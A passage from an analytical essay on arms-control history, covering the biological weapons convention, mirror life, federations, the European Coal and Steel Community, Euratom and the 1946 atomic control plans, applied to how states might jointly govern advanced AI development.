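The United States has also proposed monitoring from a distance. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system for the convention. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a newsletter essay supporting the idea, describes software that would search DNA databases, scientific papers and equipment orders for signs of weapons work. Such a system would reveal fewer secrets than a visit. But it would probably work best against careless violators, because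 a careful one would publish nothing and hide its purchases.

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, defends the Biological Weapons Convention despite its weakness. He gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not spread in the way many people feared. It is hard to know how much credit it deserves, because many armies may simply have found germs slow and unpredictable. An unverified ban can help states coordinate on giving up a weapon that does not tempt them much, but it offers little protection if one large violator could decide a conflict.

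### Whether the grades follow the outcomes

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of their 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. They knew how each negotiation had ended when they graded the technology, so it is worth checking whether the outcome could have influenced the grade.

The most troubling comparison is between chemical weapons and biological weapons after 1953. Vaynman and Volpe grade both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemical weapons with the technologies that have few uses, where they expect intrusive inspection to succeed, and biological weapons in the dead zone, where they expect it to fail. These placements match the outcomes, since the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections and the biological convention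 has none. If chemical weapons were also placed in the dead zone, their convention would be a clear counterexample to the theory.

They justify its placement by the small role of chemical weapons in armed forces, but they grade the role of biological weapons as small too. The grades may be too coarse to capture a real difference between the two. An army needs tonnes of chemical agent, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample.

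The dates are also convenient for the theory. Military and civilian rockets become easy to tell apart in 1970, between the failed freeze and SALT I, and military and civilian space technology becomes hard to tell apart that same year, between the Outer Space Treaty and the anti-satellite talks. For rockets, the intelligence estimates are good independent evidence because the analysts who wrote them weren't defending a theory of arms control. The date for biology has weaker support. Scientists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, but the modern biotechnology industry took off only after they learned to splice genes in 1973, a year after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

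Vaynman and Volpe also treat missing agreements unevenly. They count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, but call the same result neutral for early firearms and hypersonic vehicles because other factors made limits unattractive. It seems unlikely that many governments were eager to limit motor vehicles either.

Other people could use their codebook to grade the technologies again, ideally without knowing how the talks went. Until somebody does, the theory is more useful for identifying the problems negotiators will have to solve than for predicting whether they will solve them.

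### Restraint on mirror life

Mirror life is an unusual case because scientists are trying to prevent something that nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, many antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might not stop it.

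In December 2024 a group of 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning and estimated that the ability to create such organisms was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The danger is uncertain, since no one has observed a mirror organism. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language summary of the debate, reports that British scientific advisers thought reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

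The moratorium has held so far. Its lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large American grant for mirror-cell research. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes this to five conditions. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, it was small enough to coordinate, and its pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its competitive position on developing it first. Advanced AI clearly fails the last two conditions because companies and governments have invested so much in it.

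In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, mirror life has almost no integration, because no army or industry depends on it. Telling safe work from dangerous work could be harder. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, could help manufacture them, but building one would also be a direct step towards a living mirror cell. *Дзеркальне життя*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, suggests that the United States and China could agree to limit work on these ribosomes. It says Presidents Trump and Xi had been expected to discuss a ban in September 2026, but does not establish whether they did.

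Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science foundation GESDA, argued at a meeting for starting with narrow red lines rather than a sweeping framework that tried to anticipate every danger (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*).

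So far the restraint has been fairly easy. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium today, and a state has little to gain from building one first because it could infect the state's own population. Restraint will be harder to maintain if a small laboratory that disagrees with everybody else can afford to do the work.

### Where advanced AI falls

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that could not be a weapon or carry one, including components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, such as electricity, and methods of industrial production. Most of these would have been widespread, with military and civilian uses that were hard to tell apart. States have never agreed to limit them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe thought that would be misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting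 them.

Vaynman and Volpe extend the theory to AI in their conclusion. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would have to examine a system's inner workings, and states would refuse because they would be using the same kind of system throughout their armies and economies. They infer that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

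This is an extrapolation from two expected grades. The grades look reasonable, but AI differs from electricity in its stakes. If a race could end in catastrophe or lock-in, states would gain a lot from limiting it and might accept inspections that they refused for satellites. The same stakes would also make cheating more rewarding and a stolen secret more dangerous, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

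Where states cannot verify capabilities, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour, which is easier to observe. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be too late if a single breach were decisive. Rules on behaviour are also hard to negotiate. According to *WP* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Russian and American delegates weakened a draft on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva in September 2026. They removed requirements that such weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a human recheck targets chosen by an algorithm.

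People who are more hopeful about an AI treaty usually start with the hardware. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) applies the theory to each stage of AI development and finds ambiguity between civilian and military use at every stage. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics on a battlefield, and a customer-service model could analyse intelligence. Of the main inputs (data, algorithms and computing power), Hickey considers computing power the most promising for telling civilian from military work. An algorithm can fit on a memory stick, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them need a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

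But finding a data centre is easier than knowing what it is for. Hickey concedes that computers used for climate models could also run simulations for military planners. American intelligence had the same problem with Soviet rockets in 1962. It knew where the launch sites were but could not distinguish the space programme from the missile force.

One way around this is to limit specific weapon platforms that use AI, as Hickey proposes. A missile is recognisable whatever software it runs. Such a treaty could make accidental war less likely, but it would not restrict the race to superintelligence.

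The other way is to limit all very large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then have to find out how much computing had taken place, but not what it was for. Low distinguishability would matter much less, because a violator could not pass off a forbidden run as civilian work. However, the parties would give up the civilian benefits of models above the limit.

High integration would still be a problem. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, and an inspector who could measure its work might also learn how to steal a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason for optimism, because states agreed to intrusive inspections while chemical companies won limits on inspectors' access to protect their trade secrets. But those states were giving up a weapon that their armed forces hardly needed, whereas an AI treaty would require them to allow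 inspections of a technology that their armed forces increasingly rely on.

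## Choosing between a treaty, a shared agency and a federation

A treaty that capped all very large AI training runs would still leave rival programmes just below the cap, each ready to exceed it. States that find this too dangerous can accept tighter commitments. The table lists the main arrangements, from least to most binding.

| Arrangement | What it can do that the one above cannot | What members give up |
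|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit, with each state relying on its own intelligence | | The right to exceed the limit |
| Treaty limit with inspectors | Produce evidence that every party can use | Some secrecy |
| Shared agency that regulates national firms | Make rules for firms and fine them directly | Control of policy for one industry |
| Shared agency that owns or runs the technology | Replace rival programmes with one | The national programme |
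| Federation whose members keep some forces | Make laws on every listed matter and try individuals who break them | The final say on those matters |
| World state with all the major weapons | Overrule any member by force | The means to resist |

Joint ownership makes cheating easier to recognise. Under a treaty limit, inspectors who find a uranium enrichment plant have to work out how much it produces. If only the agency may enrich uranium, any other plant is a breach, whatever its owner wants it for. But every member then depends on the agency for its fuel.

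A federation can also punish the individuals responsible for a violation, because a federal court could try the minister who ordered it. A treaty body that catches a government cheating can usually do little except sanction the whole country, which hurts millions of people who had no part in it.

### Kant's league of free states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that states with no common law are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because none has given the others a guarantee of peace. Individuals escape the same condition by setting up a government with courts and police. By that reasoning, states should form a world republic whose laws bind them all. Kant saw that they did not want one, so he settled for a league of free states, which he called a "negative surrogate".

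Kant's league would try to end all wars, rather than a single war as a peace treaty does. It would have no power to legislate for its members or coerce them. Kant expected it to grow from one powerful republic, since citizens who must fight and pay for a war are slow to vote for one. He admitted the league would always be in danger of breaking down.

In 1784 Kant wanted a federation with the power to coerce its members. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, argues that he never gave up that ideal but came to see the voluntary league as the only legitimate way to reach it. People who leave a lawless condition for even a bad state gain some law, but a country that already has laws could lose them if others forced it into a union. A republic outvoted by dictatorships, for example, might have to give up its free press. This explains Kant's position better than the charge of inconsistency,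 which many readers have made because he elsewhere attacked people who lower a moral demand to suit what seems practical.

Kant also warned that laws lose force as a government's territory expands, producing a "soulless despotism" that eventually collapses into anarchy. Kleingeld takes this as an objection only to a world state formed by violence. *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state* disagrees, pointing out that Kant thought most civil societies began with violence, so a violent origin can't be what makes a state despotic. If size itself is the danger, a voluntary federation would face it too. Kant's expectation that an oversized despotism would collapse is also less reassuring if AI can enforce a ruler's orders equally well at any distance.

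### Whether a federation needs an enemy

Kant was mostly concerned with why states ought to unite, whereas the American political scientist William Riker asked when they do in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964). Riker treated a federation as a bargain between politicians who want to control more territory without conquest and others who are willing to give up some independence to join. He argued that such bargains succeed only when the members have a military or diplomatic reason to unite. Usually they need protection from an outside threat, though they may also want to share in an aggression that none could manage alone. The American states of 1787 fit the theory well, because they had British forts and Spanish colonies on their borders.

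Threats are far more common than federations, which weakens this evidence. Riker's condition may well be necessary for federation, but it is far from sufficient. Most threatened states have formed alliances instead, which let them keep more independence. But an ally can desert, so states have most reason to federate when they doubt that a promise of help would be kept and fear the outsider more than they fear one another.

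Plans for larger unions have differed in whether they included every country. In *Union Now* (1939), the journalist Clarence Streit wanted the democracies to unite and intimidate the fascist states, which gave the union an obvious enemy. In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn attempted something harder, rewriting the United Nations Charter article by article for a union of the whole world.

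Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes a proposal under which the world's people would elect the UN General Assembly, which would take charge of peace and security. An Executive Council without vetoes would replace the Security Council. All countries would dismantle their armed forces in stages over ten years, until only a World Peace Force had weapons. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government. A tribunal of fifteen would recommend solutions to political disputes that the courts could not settle, and a recommendation would become binding if four fifths of the Assembly accepted it.

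Clark and Sohn gave the new body authority only over war and disarmament, but they also made the Charter easier to amend so that the body's powers could grow. Baratta presents this ease of amendment as a strength. It should also be the most worrying feature for anyone who fears lock-in, because the same body would have the only army.

Baratta says the book contributed substantially to the disarmament movement of the following years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed "general and complete disarmament" at the United Nations, and in September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators issued the McCloy–Zorin agreement, which called for disarmament in stages, inspectors whom no state could veto and a United Nations peace force. The agreement was a statement of principles for later talks, not the complete plan that Baratta calls it. The two sides had not agreed whether inspectors could count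 the weapons each country still kept, and the talks produced no treaty on general disarmament.

Riker's theory would have predicted this, since a world union has nobody outside it to threaten it. Riker later allowed that an internal threat could also hold a federation together, and a nuclear war would threaten everyone. But a shared danger brings governments together most easily when it doesn't come from one of them. An asteroid would threaten Washington and Beijing alike, whereas an American missile threatens Beijing because Americans control it. Chinese leaders may therefore think that disarming would put them in more danger. An AI that had escaped human control would be more like the asteroid. It could be the outside threat that a world union otherwise lacks, provided that leaders feared it more than they feared each other's AI.

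A coalition of democracies building AI together would easily meet Riker's condition, because it could unite against China. But uniting against China would make it harder to bring China into the agreement later.

Success could also undermine a world federation. If members joined because they feared war, and the federation abolished war, they would have less reason to stay. The federation could keep them in by holding all the weapons, but then no member could leave if it became tyrannical.

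According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks that the struggle for recognition makes a global monopoly on legitimate force "inevitable". Roughly, his argument is that groups will keep fighting until others accept them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this. Even if Wendt is right, a world state could come far too late to help with a technology that might be decisive within decades.

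### A union without a ruler

Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) proposes a middle course between independent states and a world state. Deudney argues that people need protection both from war between states and from a government that nobody can resist. A world state might end wars between states but make such a government inescapable. His alternative is a "negarchy", a union whose members restrain one another with no ruler above them.

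Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. He argued in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) that the early union was not really a state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but that its members were not fully independent either. The states kept their own militias, and the federal constitution divided power among bodies that could block each other. Deudney quotes the politician John C. Calhoun, who distinguished the positive power to act from the negative power to prevent action. A negarchy spreads this negative power very widely.

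Deudney thinks a union could work better for the whole world than it did for the Americans. A world union would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need a large army or a president able to command one. On this argument, the lack of an outside threat makes a world union harder to form but safer once it exists.

Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, doubts that the union would be strong enough. If members kept their nuclear weapons, any of them could defy it, and the quarrel could end in nuclear war. If they gave the weapons up, each would want to be certain that the others had too. In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would trust its safety to an Atomic Development Authority, an agency that would have owned the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was inadequate. Craig concludes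 that only a world government that held all the weapons of war could reassure everyone.

Craig also argues that the union Deudney describes would be American power under another name, because Americans and their allies would supply most of the officials and ideas. Russia and China would refuse to join. But they would have even more reason to refuse a world state with an army, and Craig accepts that they would reject one dominated by a single power. His objections weaken Deudney's proposal, but they don't make his own easier to achieve.

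The American union also failed after about seventy years, when its members fought a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Slavery had divided them from the beginning, so the war does not prove that every negarchy will fail, but it shows what can happen when members keep armies and disagree about something they consider fundamental. In a union of nuclear powers, even one such war could be catastrophic.

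### The European Coal and Steel Community

The most successful shared agency for the materials of war began on 9 May 1950, when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and West German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Armies needed steel for tanks and guns, and steelmakers needed coal. If neither country controlled these industries alone, neither could easily prepare for war against the other.

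Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the talks. The six countries signed a treaty in April 1951, and the High Authority began work in August 1952, 27 months after Schuman's announcement.

Nine people ran the European Coal and Steel Community. They promised not to take instructions from any government, and their decisions bound coal and steel firms directly. They could tax production, normally at up to 1% of its value, and use the money to support loans and retrain workers. They could also demand information from firms, ask to see large investment plans in advance, forbid cartels and mergers, and impose fines. A firm or government that objected could go to a new Court of Justice, and an assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss all nine by a two-thirds vote.

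The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community protected its members by making each country's coal and steel industry visible to its neighbours and dependent on them. It did not own any mines or steelworks, and it had no power to limit weapons. It treated steel for tanks and steel for bridges alike, so it did not have to distinguish military from civilian production, but a government could still use the steel for tanks.

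In 1953 the High Authority opened a common market in coal and steel by removing tariffs and quotas. It also financed housing for workers. It had less success against powerful interests. When it broke up the agency that sold the Ruhr's coal, three new agencies took over and kept coordinating their sales.

The European Coal and Steel Community faced its hardest test in 1959, when cheap oil and imported coal left European mines with huge unsold stocks. The treaty allowed the High Authority to impose production quotas in a crisis, but only if the Council of Ministers, which represented the governments, agreed. The Council refused, and governments dealt with the problem largely on their own. The power was eventually used in 1980, when the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, obtained the Council's agreement and imposed quotas on steel.

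France and Germany have not fought since, but the Community was not the only reason. Germany was defeated and occupied, American troops were stationed there, and the six countries had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, as Riker's theory requires. Nuclear weapons were also making coal and steel less important to the balance of power. The Community's clearest achievement was to settle who would control the Ruhr. West Germany escaped restrictions that applied only to it, and France gained a say over German industry that it could not have kept indefinitely through occupation.

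### Euratom and the French bomb

In 1957 the same six countries created Euratom, a nuclear energy community that began work in 1958. On paper it had a power that the High Authority lacked, because its treaty makes enriched uranium and plutonium the property of the Community and gives a Supply Agency the exclusive right to arrange contracts for nuclear materials. Inspectors check that users do not divert the materials from their declared purposes.

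Community ownership is more limited than it seems. Whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's rules. The Community owns only material under Euratom's safeguards, which don't cover material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. A government can therefore remove material from both Community ownership and inspection by putting it to military use.

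Some of Euratom's early supporters wanted it to serve only peaceful purposes. The French government wanted to keep the option of a bomb, and the treaty left France free to build one. France tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960, about two years after Euratom started work. None of the other five founding members has built a nuclear weapon, but Euratom was only one of several restraints on them.

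An AI agency could have the same weakness. Its treaty might give members joint ownership of all advanced chips, but include a national security exemption that let each government train whatever it liked in a military data centre. Legal title would not prevent this, so the agency would need physical control of the chips, or at least the right to inspect military sites.

### The European army and the German limits

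The six had already tried to go much further. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the United States wanted West Germany to provide troops for the defence of Europe. French leaders did not want a new German army, so in October they proposed a European one. In May 1952 the six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common budget and a nine-member Commissariat. German divisions would have served in an integrated force, and members would have needed the Commissariat's permission to produce weapons.

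On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without debating its substance. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so the threat seemed less urgent. Britain had stayed out, which left France to balance Germany without it. France also stood to lose control of much of its own army to control a German one. Riker's theory can explain the failure, since the threat had eased. A simpler explanation is that NATO already protected France without requiring it to merge its forces with other countries'.

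The governments agreed on a replacement in less than two months. Under the Paris agreements of October 1954, West Germany would join NATO and the Western European Union, a defence pact that included Britain. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany also accepted limits on missiles, warships and strategic bombers. Its allies could relax some of these limits by a two-thirds vote if NATO's commander recommended it. In return, the occupation ended, and Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the European mainland.

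This was much looser than a European army, and its checks were weak. The pact's arms control agency never obtained the legal right to enter private factories without permission. Adenauer's promise was also limited to production on German territory. In 1957 and 1958, West German ministers secretly discussed producing nuclear weapons jointly with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended the talks. West Germany later gave up nuclear weapons more completely by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

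West Germany never built a nuclear bomb. The limits it had accepted probably held because breaking them would have endangered the American promise to defend it, which it valued more. That outside guarantee did much of what a federation would otherwise have had to do to keep the limits in place. No stronger power exists to offer the United States and China a similar guarantee, and neither would accept limits that applied only to itself.

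### Plans to internationalise aviation

A generation earlier, governments had considered putting aviation, another dual-use technology, under common control before its full military effects were known. By 1932 many people expected bombers to destroy cities at the start of the next war. Banning bombers did not seem enough, because a country with a large airline could convert its airliners to carry bombs. At the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva that February, the French minister André Tardieu proposed putting civil air transport under international control and reserving the heaviest bombers for the League of Nations. In November the French proposed a further plan that included a European air transport organisation and an international air force.

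The two halves of the French proposals depended on each other. A common airline would have stopped states from using civil aviation as a reserve of bombers, and the League's air force would have punished any state that tried. But somebody had to command that air force, and states that disliked the existing borders suspected it would mainly protect France and its allies. Germany had another reason to object, because the peace treaty of 1919 denied it military aircraft and its airline was the part of aviation where it could compete. Britain wanted to keep bombers for what it called police purposes in its empire.

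The conference adopted none of this, and Germany walked out in October 1933. Within a few years, Junkers 52s, a type of plane that Germany's airline also flew, were dropping bombs in Spain.

Agreement might not have been enough, because an airliner owned by an international company would still have needed an airfield, and the country around the airfield could have seized the plane overnight. A shared agency can reduce this danger by spreading its property among members so that no single seizure is decisive. It can also make the property useless to anyone who seizes it, which was difficult with aeroplanes but may be easier with computers.

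### A High Authority for AI

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" control of AI tries to do this with computing power. It would set up an international organisation with a fast-moving executive modelled on the High Authority. The organisation would gather most of the chips used for frontier AI into a few secure sites, starting with existing data centres. All AI research that used more than a certain amount of computing power would take place there, and member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes under supervision. Countries would gradually regain control of some of the computing power as the situation became safer.

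The organisation could punish a violator by restricting its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would need larger majorities. Members could also act without the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off a dangerous project remotely, and as a last resort a single state could attack a data centre with missiles. The organisation would build its sites far from cities to limit casualties from such an attack.

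In Deudney's terms, this spreads the power to prevent much more widely than the power to act. If 30% of members can stop a project, any six of twenty members with equal votes could shut it down. That would strongly protect against a captured executive, but it would also let six members threaten to shut down everyone else's AI in a dispute about trade. The proposal includes the caveat that the right threshold may be higher, possibly above half.

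The missile option is much harder to justify. It is supposed to work even if the organisation has fallen into the wrong hands, but the sites would be on the territory of a country that might have nuclear weapons. A state that used it would risk the kind of war that the agreement was meant to prevent. An organisation with far better AI than its members might also be able to defend itself.

The comparison with coal and steel has two weaknesses. The High Authority regulated firms that went on owning their plants, whereas this organisation would take control of the most valuable equipment in the world. The High Authority could also largely ignore secret production, because nobody can hide a large steel industry, but AI research may become easier to hide. By the proposal's estimate, each year better training methods triple what a given amount of computing can achieve, and improvements after training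 triple it again. At that rate, work that needs 81,000 chips today would need 9,000 in a year and 1,000 in two years.

Under the proposal, the organisation's exclusive control is expected to expand as AI becomes more efficient. To keep up, it would have to extend its authority from a few giant data centres to thousands of ordinary ones. A body that began as an agency for frontier AI could end up governing most of the computing industry, with powers closer to a federation's. Governments should decide before they sign whether they would accept that expansion, and who could stop it.

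Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) prefers an Intelsat-style coalition of democracies, partly because a project with at least a temporary monopoly on AGI could slow down at dangerous moments. A project under the United Nations would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but Forethought thinks it less feasible and more likely to reach stalemate in the Security Council.

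### The case for no shared body

Governments could also leave AI development to private companies and regulate them. Several competing companies are less likely than one project to give anybody control of everything, and a legislature can correct a bad regulation without asking other countries. Forethought supports an international project only tentatively, partly because of this alternative. It worries that a joint project would be an unusual kind of institution, make slow or poor decisions, and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

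Under national regulation, competition between companies would leave less time to make AI systems safe, and private companies may be unable to keep hostile governments from stealing their models. National regulation also does nothing about foreign companies. It could slow the most careful country while others caught up, so it works best if AI progress is gradual and no lead is decisive.

A single national project would be easier to secure than a group of companies. It would also be quicker to direct than a coalition and might be less likely to fall behind, since it would not need several governments to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but considers how to make one less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse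 the training of new models. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

These measures address accidents better than abuse of power. A president determined to misuse the project could try to replace the board or ignore it, and other countries would have no vote and no way to shut the project down. Allies would have to rely on American courts and elections, and China on its own intelligence services.

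Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal includes some protection against an endless race. The project would develop ways of verifying international agreements, and its leaders would have to remain willing to give up building AGI quickly if they could not do it safely. A national project could also make a treaty easier to carry out, because a government can stop its own programme more readily than a dozen companies. The government would still need a rival willing to stop as well, and a way for both to stop without either having to go first and leave itself exposed.

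## Deciding who gives up what first

In late 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was secretly trying to build its own. If the Americans scrapped their bombs before inspections began, they could not tell whether the Soviet project had stopped. But if the Soviets admitted inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, they would show an armed rival where to find their mines and laboratories. Any scheme for common control had to set the order of these concessions.

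*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to draw lessons for AI and similar technologies, describes the main plans of the next few months. Five of them either proposed a definite order of concessions or left the order to negotiation.

| Plan | First step | When the American bombs go | Who could stop partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Countries share basic science | Last, after inspections and the exchange of secrets | Either side, but the United States would still have its bombs |
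| State Department, December 1945 | The same | Late, though a stage could begin before the previous one was complete | Either side, but one unfinished stage need not hold up the rest |
| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | The United States shares some theory, then an international authority takes control of uranium | No date set | The United States, with its plants still on its own soil |
| Baruch, June 1946 | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | Only once controls and penalties are working | The United States, at little cost |
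| Gromyko, June 1946 | Every country bans the bomb | Within three months | The Soviet Union, at little cost |

### The first staged plans

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb and negotiate, but he did not set out an order for the steps. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the war, proposed one in a memorandum to the Secretary of State, James Byrnes. In Bush's first stage, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research in every country. In the second, United Nations inspectors would start work while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after that.

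The first stage of Bush's plan was a test of whether the Soviets would open their laboratories at all. Much of the basic science was already public, so the Americans would lose little if the Soviets took the information and gave nothing back. Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more accommodating. When he found that it hadn't, he adopted a modified version of Bush's plan.

The State Department's version, drafted under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous stage was complete, so a quarrel over access to one mine would not hold up everything else. But the United States might have to hand over secrets before it knew whether the inspections worked. Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow in December 1945. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to restore them. The United Nations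 set up its Atomic Energy Commission the following month and told it to proceed by separate stages, completing each one successfully before starting the next.

### The Atomic Development Authority

Five consultants to the State Department wrote the most detailed plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). People usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and three of the other consultants were industrial executives.

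The Acheson-Lilienthal Report describes a search for a workable inspection system, which ended in the unanimous conclusion that none would work if countries kept their own dangerous plants. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the bomb and know as much as the people running the plants. They would also have to keep up with new methods, since they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students.

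The consultants worried even more about the people involved. Able scientists would not want a career of auditing and suspicion. Local people would resent foreigners with special privileges asking about their work, and some officials would threaten or bribe them. Each country would also suspect others of evading the inspectors, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that enrich uranium, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could be licensed to make radioactive materials for medicine, run small research reactors and eventually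 generate power.

This monopoly would make cheating easier to spot, since even opening a uranium mine would be a violation. A secret bomb programme would need a chain of forbidden plants, which the consultants thought no country could hide. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in. The Authority's engineers would also visit licensed reactors to give advice, and would learn more that way than a police force would.

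### Fuel that was supposed to be safe

An Authority that ran every reactor might control much of the world's electricity supply. To avoid this, the consultants wanted it to lease out "denatured" uranium and plutonium. The Authority would mix the explosive form of each element with other forms, so that the fuel would run a power station but not make an effective bomb. They estimated that about half of all atomic power could then be under national or private control. A country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

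People soon questioned how much safety denaturing gave. In April 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, assembled a group of its scientists to examine the question, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. It fails most clearly for plutonium, because a bomb designer can use almost any mixture that an ordinary power reactor produces. Diluted uranium, which fuels most nuclear power stations today, is a better barrier, but a country with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution.

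Without safe fuel, the Authority would have had to either own the power reactors as well or inspect them closely. Owning them would have made it far more powerful than the consultants intended, and inspecting them would have brought back much of the problem they were trying to avoid. Uranium also turned out to be more common than people believed in 1946, which had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s, according to the Los Alamos laboratory article *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency, set up in 1957, got a narrower job. It mainly oversees nuclear activities and does not own the industry.

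The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. But each time the Authority reclassified a safe activity as dangerous, countries would have had to give up work that the original bargain had left to them. An order of concessions that looked fair when they signed could have become quite unfair by the last stage.

### What would happen if the Authority collapsed

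The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants, because a United Nations guard would be little more than a token force against the host country's army. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could take over those on theirs, so the first would not gain a large lead.

Spreading nuclear plants among several countries would have protected only those countries and their allies. If the agreement had collapsed, several countries could also have been left with equipment they could not have built themselves. But in 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret projects. Spreading the plants would have removed one reason for those projects.

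The balance would take years to build, and the plan strongly favored the United States in the meantime. One of the consultants' criteria was that "any nation such as the United States" should still be secure compared with others if the plan failed. They concluded that the United States would be, because American plants would stay in America throughout the transition. They did not apply the same test to the Soviet Union. If the plan collapsed, the Soviet Union might already have let foreign geologists survey its territory while still facing American bombs.

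Some of the order was fixed, because the Authority had to control raw materials before it could do much else and needed the relevant knowledge before it started work in each field. The United States would therefore share its knowledge in steps. It would first explain enough theory for others to judge the proposal. Once the Authority was set up, the United States would give it most of the remaining science. The Authority would learn industrial methods when it was ready to run plants, and how to build a bomb only when it took over research on explosives.

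The first disclosure would have been limited. A committee had recently sorted American atomic secrets into those to publish at once, those to publish eventually and those to keep until international control was working. The consultants thought the negotiations would need facts only from the first group and perhaps a third of the second. Acheson's committee estimated that this information could save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five to build a bomb.

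The consultants left the rest of the timetable to diplomats, including when the United States would stop making bombs, which was the question that mattered most to the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan required the United States to stop at some stage, but not as soon as the Authority started work.

The consultants defended the sacrifice by pointing out that the American monopoly could not last. They reported general agreement that the position would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb after about three and a half years, so the United States had less time to bargain with its lead than the consultants had supposed.

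### Baruch's hidden veto

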